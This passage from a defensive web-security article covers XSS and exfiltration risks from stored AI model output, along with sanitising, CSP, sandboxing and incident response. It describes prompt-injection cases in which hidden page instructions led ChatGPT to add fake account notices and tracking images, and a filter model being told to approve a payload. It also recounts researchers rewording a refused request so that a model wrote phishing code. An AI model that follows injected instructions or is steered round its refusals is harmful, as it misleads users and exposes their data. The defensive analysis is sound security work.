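A cleaned string can also become dangerous because of where the application inserts it. GitHub Advisory Database's *DOMPurify is vulnerable to mutation-XSS via Re-Contextualization* (2026) describes a case that researchers at the security firm Fluid Attacks found in DOMPurify 3.3.1. Their test application cleaned some markup, then wrapped it in another element before inserting it. Within certain elements, the browser ignores quotation marks and attributes and looks only for the closing tag. An attacker could put such a closing tag inside an image's description, where DOMPurify read it as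 text. In the new wrapper, the tag ended the element early, and the browser treated what followed as live markup.

Six wrappers had this effect in the test, while an ordinary block element did not. Cure53 changed the library in version 3.3.2 to prevent it. The application is at least partly at fault because it broke the rule against altering cleaned HTML. The advisory says that sanitising can't guarantee safety in every later context. It recommends cleaning the markup as close as possible to where the application inserts it, and not building HTML by joining strings.

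INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65914* (2026), the catalogue entry for this flaw, appeared on July 23, nearly four months after the advisory, so a team that waited for the CVE number before updating would have been late. INCIBE rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10 and GitHub Advisory Database rates it 6.9, but both classify it as medium severity.

### What the 2026 advisories require

GitLab lists 21 advisories under 2026 for DOMPurify, a security library. Most describe flaws that can be exploited only under conditions an ordinary chat page can avoid.

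| Main condition | Advisories |
|---|---:|
| The application has DOMPurify clean existing page elements in place instead of a string | 7 |
| The application uses unusual settings or adds its own functions to the cleaning process | 6 |
| The application relies on DOMPurify to remove template expressions | 3 |
| The application puts cleaned HTML inside a special element | 3 |
| Another flaw has already let the attacker alter JavaScript's built-in objects | 2 |

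The categories overlap somewhat, and two of the entries about special elements seem to describe nearly the same flaw. None of the 21 describes an attack on an application that cleans a string with the default settings, inserts it unchanged into an ordinary element and has no other flaw. This is a strong reason to keep the library's default settings.

A developer might try to sanitise model output with DOMPurify before passing it to a template engine. DOMPurify has a setting that strips template expressions, but Cure53 does not recommend it for production and advises against letting a template engine parse users' HTML at all.

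A DOMPurify advisory describes something close to a delayed payload. DOMPurify let developers approve custom elements, which are page components with their own code. In version 3.4.11, such an element could keep an attribute that the developer's rule should have removed. According to GitLab, the attribute was inert when DOMPurify cleaned the HTML, but became dangerous if the element's code later inserted the attribute's value as HTML. A developer who checked the cleaned string would have found nothing wrong.

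The number of advisories is also a reason to update promptly. One describes an incomplete repair in version 3.4.16, so an application that installed the March fix and then stopped updating would have missed many later fixes.

### When to clean

Cleaning model output only when it is saved isn't enough if someone may open it a year later. Many applications clean text this way, which is attractive because they do the work once and store only approved markup.

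The code that displays the record may change. Even if it doesn't, an application can display the same answer differently in live and reopened chats, as in CVE-2025-43714. Developers also can't predict every place where the text will go. HTML encoding that suits a web page would be wrong for a script block and useless in an e-mail template.

Updating the sanitiser also doesn't clean markup that the application has already stored. Markup that the application sanitised with DOMPurify 3.3.1 and saved in January may still contain the closing tag that version 3.3.2 removes.

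Text can change after the first save. In Securitum's test, the agent could edit markup already in the review panel. Imports from another system and repairs made directly in the database can also bypass the cleaning code.

| When the application cleans | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At saving | One cleaning per record, and some protection for programs that forget to clean | Old records keep old rules, and the final context is unknown |
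| At display | Current rules for every record, chosen for the right context | Every page and program that shows the record has to do it |
| At both | A mistake at one point need not expose the reader | More work, and the risk that each team relies on the other |

An application needs to clean model output each time it displays that output. Old records are then cleaned under the current rules, even if the payload was saved in 2024. However, developers may forget to do this in some places, such as an export or a nightly report that a different team wrote. Cleaning the output before saving it can reduce the harm there, provided that nobody treats it as a reason to skip cleaning at display.

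An application that both sanitises and encodes model output should sanitise it when saving and encode it only when displaying it. Sanitising twice is normally harmless, but encoding twice turns an ampersand in a product name into `&amp;amp;`, which the customer sees as `&amp;`. A developer who notices this may remove the wrong encoding. It also helps to keep the model's original Markdown in a field that no page displays directly, so that if the sanitising rules change, the application can regenerate the page instead of repairing old HTML.

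A cache can recreate the problem on a small scale if an application keeps finished HTML to save time. The application should discard that HTML whenever the display code or the sanitiser changes. In one example, Nalpas's code stores replies in the browser for up to an hour and checks each one before reusing it.

### Links and images that remain

A page that removes all scripts may still display an attacker's link or load an attacker's image. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on May 29, 2026, demonstrates the danger. The researchers added hidden instructions to a public web page, opened it in Firefox and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the page correctly, then added what looked like an account notice about a new device, with a clickable link to the researchers' site. Nothing on the page showed that the link came from an outside source.

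In another test, the reply included a QR code, which ChatGPT's page loaded from the researchers' storage. On a computer, people can hover over a link to see where it leads, and password managers and blocklists can warn them about it. Scanning a QR code moves them to a phone, where those protections no longer apply.

The images also worked as trackers. Each time ChatGPT's page displayed the answer, the browser requested the image, and the researchers received the reader's IP address, browser details and the time. Reopening a saved chat would presumably send the request again, as with the icon in LibreChat. The image URLs were fixed, so they didn't carry any of the user's conversation in these tests.

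Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI under a title that mentioned XSS and data exfiltration. OpenAI could not reproduce it from the details given. The title of the revised report of May 1 mentioned cross-origin data leakage and phishing instead. The published tests support this title better, since none of them ran script. OpenAI's programme first classed the revised report as not applicable and later as a duplicate. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, reported that the flaw was still open when Permiso published. The Register reproduced it the same day, according to *ChatGPhish* (2026) by CloudEagle, a software management company.

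OpenAI first acted against images that leak conversations in 2023, when it introduced the server check on image addresses instead of blocking all images from outside sites. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this "half-baked", noting that the iOS app did not yet have the check and that an attacker might hide data in file names or subdomains. Tenable's later leak through Bing addresses supported his general doubt.

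Permiso doesn't explain how its images got past the check. An image address that is the same for every reader reveals only that someone opened the answer, so a check designed to catch private text might reasonably let it through. Such an image would still allow tracking and fake notices.

Most business applications can set stricter rules than ChatGPT because they need fewer outside resources. The shop could allow images only from its own product catalogue and links only to its own pages. If it needed other images, its server could fetch them, which would hide the reader's IP address and browser, but the attacker would still receive any text in the image's address. Asking the reader before loading an image prevents automatic leaks, but a reader who trusts the assistant may well agree to load it.

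An approved host must also prevent outsiders from publishing files, reading the request logs or setting up redirects. For links, an application can display the real destination beside the text and mark any link that came from a page the model read. TanStack's advice to apply a policy to outbound links and remote images therefore needs as much attention as its advice on raw HTML. DOMPurify's default settings don't apply such a policy, since they keep ordinary web links and images.

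### A second model as a filter

A developer could also use a second model to check each reply and block any that look dangerous. For scripts, this is a poor substitute for encoding because the filter has to detect each attack, even if it is split up, disguised or written for an unfamiliar browser feature.

The filter also has to read the attacker's text. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* describes models as operations that mix inputs from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. A filtering model does the same, so an attacker can add a sentence telling it to approve the reply. Limiting the filter's answer to "allow" or "block" prevents it from writing a payload, but it can still give the wrong answer.

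A useful evaluation of a filter has to measure both the share of real payloads it misses and the share of harmless replies it blocks. If a filter misses one payload in a hundred and each attempt is independent, an attacker who files 100 tickets has about a 63% chance of getting at least one payload through. If the filter also blocks one harmless reply in 200, an application with 10,000 replies a day would block about 50 harmless ones. A help forum for web developers would probably block more, because its ordinary answers contain script.

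Test attacks also need to come from people who know how the filter works. Pulipaka and colleagues added a warning to one model's system prompt, and it seemed very effective against false memories until they designed attacks around it. A filter is a different kind of defence, but it could also look better than it is if tested only on a fixed collection of payloads.

Delayed payloads are also harder to filter, because a filter that approves a reply when the application saves it can check the text only against the page as it exists then. Running the filter again at each display would be slow and take a lot of computing power, and its result might change from one day to the next, whereas encoding gives the same result every time.

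A second model is more useful for text that is dangerous because of its meaning, such as a false payment address or a fake account notice. Encoding rules cannot detect these because they consist of ordinary characters. A filter could hold such a reply for a person to check, or add it to the monitoring that OWASP recommends. The review page should show the reply as plain text, because rendering the markup would run any script the filter had caught.

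## Limiting what a script can do if it runs

A saved payload can still run if a developer overlooks a page that displays model output or if the sanitiser has a flaw. A second line of defence, such as a content security policy (CSP), can then stop the script from starting or limit what it can reach. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the CSP standard, states that a CSP is not meant as the first line of defence and does not replace output encoding.

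### Nonces and lists of allowed hosts

Many policies list hosts, and the browser runs any script that comes from a host on the list. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an attacker who has found an XSS flaw can get around most of these lists. These lists work only if everything an approved host returns is safe to run, but many hosts offer services that repeat part of a request inside a script, or keep copies of libraries that evaluate text in the page as code. ChatGPT's policy failed this way in October 2026 because it approved YouTube. A developer can list exact files instead of hosts, but W3C calls such lists brittle and difficult to maintain.

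A policy can also approve individual scripts with a nonce. For every response, the server generates a random value and puts it in both the policy and the script tags that the site's developers wrote. The browser runs a script tag only if the two values match. Nonces work well against delayed payloads because an attacker who plants a script in a ticket in January can't know which value the server will generate when someone opens the ticket in March. W3C requires a new value for each response and recommends that it be at least 128 bits long. Imperva found that ChatGPT once used the same nonce every time.

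Weichselbaum, in *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)*, recommends the following policy:

`script-src 'nonce-[RANDOM]' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'`

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| `'nonce-[RANDOM]'` | A script tag runs only if it has this value |
| `'strict-dynamic'` | An approved script may load further scripts, and the browser ignores any list of hosts |
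| `object-src 'none'` | The browser loads no plug-in content |
| `base-uri 'none'` | Injected markup can't redirect the page's own scripts to another site |

Developers call this a strict CSP. It also blocks script in event attributes and in link or frame addresses, which can't have a nonce. It would therefore have blocked the scripts in Lena's broken image and Rehberger's frame. Chrome has supported such policies since version 52, Edge since 79, Firefox since 52 and Safari since 15.4.

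A nonce doesn't work on a page that the server caches, because every visitor would get the same value. For these pages, Weichselbaum recommends putting a hash of each approved script in the policy. The hash is a short value that the browser calculates from the script's text, so a script with different text doesn't match.

### How a strict policy can fail

In Google's applications, about 25% of XSS flaws remained exploitable under a strict policy. The figure is probably several years old, because the page that reports it describes support for `'strict-dynamic'` in Edge as still under consideration. It also depends on how Google builds its pages, so another company's share could be quite different.

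A chat application could easily have some of these flaws. If the server writes a model's reply into a script block that has a valid nonce, any code that escapes from the surrounding text becomes part of an approved script. The page's own code can also create a script from the reply, as the `.html()` function in the JavaScript library jQuery can do when it inserts text that contains script tags. `'strict-dynamic'` then lets that script run. Some template systems add nonces automatically, and if they do so after inserting the saved reply, they will approve the attacker's script too.

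An attacker may also be able to steal a nonce. W3C describes markup that can be placed just before one of the page's real script tags to absorb that tag and its nonce. Browsers check for signs of this, but the HTML parser discards some of them before the check runs.

A policy that restricts only scripts doesn't stop fake notices, links or images. Google advises most developers to leave out rules for images, fonts and styles, because an injected script can get around them. This makes sense for XSS, but a chat page has good reason to restrict images too, since images in a model's reply can leak private text without any script, as Tenable showed with ChatGPT.

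Before enforcing a policy, developers can run it in report-only mode, in which the browser reports what it would have blocked. Reports remain useful once the policy is enforced, because a blocked script in an old ticket may be the first sign of a saved payload. A report can include the first 40 characters of the blocked script, and W3C warns that an attacker controls this text. A dashboard that displays the text as markup could itself be vulnerable to XSS.

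### Many policies are weak

The *Security* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, the HTTP Archive's survey of the web, found a CSP on 21.9% of sites. Among policies with rules for scripts, 92% contained `'unsafe-inline'`, a setting that allows scripts written directly into the page to run. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found the setting in 46.8% of the 170,057 policies it inspected in June 2026. Part of the gap arises because Report URI counted every policy, including those with no rules for scripts.

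Both figures make policies look somewhat weaker than they are. Developers often include `'unsafe-inline'` for very old browsers, and recent browsers ignore it if the policy also has a nonce or hash. But only 24.7% of the policies in Report URI's crawl contained a nonce, and 1.6% contained `'strict-dynamic'`. Report URI sells a service that collects violation reports, so it has an interest in the problem, but its explanation is plausible. To remove `'unsafe-inline'` safely, a developer has to know about every inline script on the site, and a mistake can break a page.

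### Trusted Types

A browser has many functions that interpret a string as HTML or code, and normally they accept any string. With Trusted Types, a site can use its CSP to make these functions reject ordinary strings, according to MDN's *Trusted Types API*. They then accept only values that have passed through a function written by the site's developers, such as one that runs DOMPurify.

Suppose a new employee at the online shop builds a ticket history page and inserts the saved summaries without sanitising them. If the shop enforces Trusted Types, the browser raises an error the first time the employee tests the page. Otherwise, the page works until someone opens a summary that contains a script.

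The browser checks that the string has passed through the developers' function, but doesn't check what the function did to it. MDN stresses that the developer has to supply the sanitising. A function that returns its input unchanged passes this check, and the October 2026 attack on ChatGPT went through a helper that did this. A site can limit the damage by listing the permitted functions by name in its CSP, which also shows reviewers which ones to read.

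Trusted Types also doesn't cover markup that the server puts into the page. If the server builds the ticket history, the browser parses the saved summaries with the rest of the HTML, without calling any of the guarded functions. A nonce-based CSP would still apply.

All major browser engines now support the feature, but only recently (web.dev, *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest*, 2026). Wang (2025), in *Intent to ship*, announced that Firefox would turn it on by default in version 148, and listed Chromium 83 and Safari 26 as already having it. Older browsers don't enforce the rule, but a one-line substitute for the missing feature lets the same code still send strings through the sanitiser.

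Few sites use Trusted Types so far. Report URI found the enforcing rule in 318 policies, or 0.2%. Web Almanac found a Trusted Types policy on more than 12% of mobile pages, but these pages all had the same policy, with a reporting address related to Android. Web Almanac gives no direct explanation. One widely used service probably accounts for most of these pages.

### Sandboxed frames on a separate origin

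An application can't remove all script if one of its features has to run the model's code, as ChatGPT's Preview does, but it can run that code in a sandboxed frame. web.dev's *Play safely in sandboxed IFrames* recommends removing every permission from the frame and then restoring only those it needs. A small web page may need permission to run scripts, but it rarely needs to open new windows or navigate the page around it.

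By default, a sandboxed page gets an origin that matches no other, so its scripts can't read the application's page or storage. One permission restores the page's normal origin. If the sandboxed page comes from the application's own origin, combining this permission with the one that allows scripts defeats the sandbox, because a script can then reach the surrounding page and remove the restrictions. According to a report in Mozilla's bug tracker, Firefox warns developers about this combination.

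web.dev's own example grants both permissions to a Twitter button. This is reasonable there because the button comes from Twitter's origin rather than from the site that embeds it. A developer who copied the settings for HTML stored on the application's own site would lose the protection.

Serving untrusted content from a separate origin limits the damage if someone grants the frame too many permissions, because its scripts run in an origin with no accounts or private data. A completely different domain is safer than a subdomain, because a site can set cookies for all its subdomains and other software may trust all of them.

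The frame's restrictions also don't apply if someone opens the content's address directly. This can easily happen with saved output, for example when a colleague forwards a link to an exported report. The server can keep the restrictions in place by sending them with the content. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy* describes a `sandbox` rule for this purpose, which browsers have supported since November 2016. The rule works only in the response header, not in a tag inside the page. The frame setting has worked across browsers since July 2015, according to MDN's *HTMLIFrameElement*.

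A script in a sandboxed frame can still read whatever the frame contains. If the model puts a customer's address into a chart, the script can send that address elsewhere unless a CSP for the frame prevents it. The frame can also imitate a login form. The application should therefore put only the necessary data into the frame and clearly mark where the untrusted content begins and ends.

### Checks on messages between frames

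A sandboxed frame can send messages to the page around it, such as the height of its content. In the October 2026 attack on ChatGPT, the sandbox worked, but the main page accepted a dangerous message from the frame.

MDN's *Window* advises developers not to listen for messages if they don't expect any from other sites. If they do expect some, the receiving code should always check the sender's origin and possibly the window that sent the message. Checking the window matters for sandboxed frames because their messages all have the same origin, "null", so the page can identify its own frame only by comparing the sending window with that frame's window.

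Origin checks often fail because they compare only part of the origin. SecureFlag, a training company, describes code that looks for a trusted address anywhere in the sender's origin. An attacker can pass this check by registering a longer domain that contains the trusted address. The code should check that the whole origin exactly matches one on a list of trusted origins.

Developers also have to treat the message as untrusted data. GitHub's *Missing origin verification in postMessage* shows code that runs the text of any message it receives without checking the sender, which lets any sender run code in the page. Checking the sender would fix that example, but not if the trusted frame displays model output, because an attacker's script in that frame can send messages from the right window. The page should accept only a few simple commands with limited values, such as a height between 100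 and 2,000 pixels, and never insert text from the message as HTML.

### Why protecting the cookie is not enough

The HttpOnly setting hides a cookie from scripts, and most sites that set cookies use it correctly, according to Report URI. It doesn't cover tokens in local storage.

A script in the page doesn't need to read the cookie, though. It can click buttons, fill in forms and send requests, and the browser attaches the cookie to each request. The requests come from the right session, device and network, so checks designed to catch stolen cookies don't help either.

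This used to take more work than copying a cookie, because the attacker had to learn how the site worked and write a script for it, and a redesign could break the script. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could do this work during the attack. In their design, a small injected script contacts a server that runs a model. The model sends requests to read part of the page, click something or enter text, and the script carries them out and returns the results.

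The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for two tasks in May 2025. On Twitter's site, it opened the messages tab with a single click and read the latest private conversations. On a large international bank's site, they told it to send $500 to a specific address, and it worked through tabs, menus and forms with 11 clicks and seven text entries. The bank task used about a million tokens and cost $3, mainly because the model kept rereading the page's HTML.

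The researchers simplified the test by copying the model's requests into the browser by hand and copying the results back, rather than building a working agent. They also assumed that an XSS flaw existed and did not exploit one on either site. They say the model did both tasks "reliably", but do not say how many times they tried. The bank was not vulnerable to this attack, because it requires a second factor before sending money to a new recipient.

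The experiment is still good evidence that a model can navigate an unfamiliar page from inside it. The manual copying was also the easiest part to automate. An attacker who planted such a script in a support chat would not need to know what the agents' software looked like.

The bank's second factor provides protection that HttpOnly can't. The script can click a confirmation button in the page, but it can't reach one on the customer's phone. This protects the customer only if the phone shows the amount and recipient. Support software could require a similar confirmation before an agent exports customer records or changes a payment address, though asking too often would teach agents to approve requests without reading them.

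### What the origin is allowed to do

A script gets the permissions of the origin it runs in, so the same script can do far more on some sites than on others. Hacktron, a security company, found an extreme example in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Atlas has an AI agent that can open tabs and visit pages, so ChatGPT's page needs a way to control the browser. OpenAI gave this access to every site under chatgpt.com and openai.com. Browsers normally reserve it for their own internal pages, such as the settings.

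An attacker who exploited an XSS flaw on any of those sites could therefore reach the browser's controls. After several days the researchers found one on OpenAI's forum, where the page accepted a message from another window and used an unsanitised address from it. The vulnerable code ran only for logged-in users, so the researchers used another flaw to log the visitor in first. In an ordinary browser, their script would have been largely confined to the forum.

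In Atlas, the script could open tabs and read the address of every page the user visited. When someone signs in to one site through another, the browser briefly visits an address that contains an access code. The researchers captured such a code for GitHub and used it to get into the test victim's repositories. They say the same method would work with other services.

Hacktron's claim that this was "effectively breaking the same-origin policy" is slightly overstated, as the company partly admits later. The script could read addresses, and the theft of sign-in codes was serious, but the researchers failed to run code inside other sites' pages or make the agent leak e-mails.

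Hacktron reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and OpenAI released a fix the same day in Atlas version 1.2025.288.15. OpenAI marked the report as resolved on October 28 and paid $5,000. The agent presumably still needs some access from ChatGPT's own pages, so an XSS flaw there may remain more dangerous in Atlas than in other browsers.

The forum flaw did not involve model output, but a delayed payload running on a trusted site would get the same permissions. Developers can reduce the risk by displaying model output on an origin with few permissions. The shop might put its ticket viewer on a different origin from the pages for refunds and staff accounts, and check that neither origin automatically accepts requests from the other. Adding a powerful feature to an origin also makes every existing XSS flaw on it more serious.

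### Responding to a delayed payload

A script found in a saved reply may already have run many times. The order of the steps taken in response matters, because some achieve little until others are complete.

1. Correct the display code on every page that shows the output. If that will take long, show plain text or turn off the affected page in the meantime.
2. Find and clean the saved records. Keep a protected copy of the originals as evidence, and open it only in a program that shows plain text.
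3. Clear caches, replace exported files and withdraw shared links that contain the payload.
4. End the sessions of everyone whose browser may have run the script.
5. Check the logs for what the script did, going back to when the application first saved the payload.

The team can run the corrected sanitiser over all saved replies and examine those it changes. This finds variants that a search for one known script would miss, as well as payloads nobody anticipated, but it also turns up harmless replies that contain example code. If the model produced the script because of an instruction in its memory, the team has to delete that instruction too.

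The application can clear its own cache and disable a public link, but it can't recall a report that a customer has downloaded. An exported HTML file opened from disk no longer has the site's origin, so its script can't use the customer's session on the site. The script could still show a false message or send out the file's contents, so the customer should receive a clean version.

The sessions that need ending belong mainly to the people who opened the record, such as support agents, not to the person who wrote the prompt. The server has to cancel them, because deleting a cookie from the victim's browser leaves a copied one valid. Canceling them before fixing the display would be premature, because an agent who logged in again and opened the same chat would expose the new session too.

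Cancelling a session doesn't undo what the script did with it. An attacker may have added an account, changed a recovery address or created a key that works without a login. These actions will appear in the logs under the agent's account and from the agent's usual computer, so the login won't look suspicious. Investigators should look for actions that followed soon after someone opened an affected chat, especially actions that came faster than a person could click.

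### An illustrative count

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 40 saved chats contain a working script, and staff open each chat twice a day. The script would then run 80 times a day.

| Response | Executions prevented per day |
|---|---:|
| New filter on prompts | 0 |
| Cleaning 36 of the 40 chats | 72 |
| Corrected display on every page that shows the chats | 80 |

The prompt filter may stop an attacker from planting another script, but it doesn't remove the 40 that the model has already written. Cleaning the chats removes only the scripts that the search finds. If the search misses four chats, their scripts will still run a total of eight times a day. Correcting the display works even for chats that nobody has identified.

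Cleaning also takes time. If staff clean ten chats at the end of each day, the script runs 80 times on the first day, then 60, 40 and 20, or 200 times in total before they finish. Correcting the display first removes this time pressure.

Google's 25% figure is a share of different flaws, not of attempts to exploit one, so it doesn't mean that a strict CSP would leave 20 executions a day. If all 40 scripts use the same method on the same page, the policy will probably block either all 80 executions or none.

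### When the attacker owns the page

These measures protect a site whose owner wants to keep hostile script out. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack in which the page belongs to the attacker. The page looks harmless when it arrives and contains descriptions in ordinary English instead of malicious code. During the visit, it sends them to a public model service, receives JavaScript in reply and runs it. The demonstration produced a fake login page.

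The researchers based the page on LogoKit, a real phishing campaign that adapts to the victim's e-mail address. The model refused to write code for stealing credentials, but complied when they asked for an ordinary function that sends data to a server. Each request produced slightly different code with the same effect, so a filter could not rely on matching known scripts. The code also came from a well-known model service whose traffic many companies allow through their networks.

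ITPro's *Hackers are using LLMs to generate malicious JavaScript in real time* describes the same proof of concept, although its headline suggests that criminals were already doing this. Unit 42 says that 36% of the malicious pages it detects each day assemble code in the browser, but that figure covers all such methods, most of which don't need a language model.

The attacker wants the script to run, so the attacker's site won't sanitise the model's reply or set a strict CSP. Model providers can't solve the problem by encoding their replies either, because the page can decode them.

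Unit 42 considers analysing the page's behaviour in the browser the most effective defence, because the malicious code exists only there. Palo Alto Networks sells a browser that does this, and the demonstration includes no independent measurement of how well it works. The reasoning is still sound, because a scanner that reads only the original page would find no malicious code. Unit 42 also recommends restricting unapproved model services at work, but calls this an incomplete solution. An attacker could route the requests through another server on a trusted domain. Stronger safeguards in the models would also help, but they couldn't simply block functions that send a form to a server, because these have many legitimate uses.

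The same-origin policy still stops a script on the attacker's page from reading the victim's bank account or company tickets in another tab, so the attacker depends on what the victim types into the page. A password manager normally won't offer the bank's password on a different domain, and a passkey, a login credential that the browser ties to the real site, won't work there at all.
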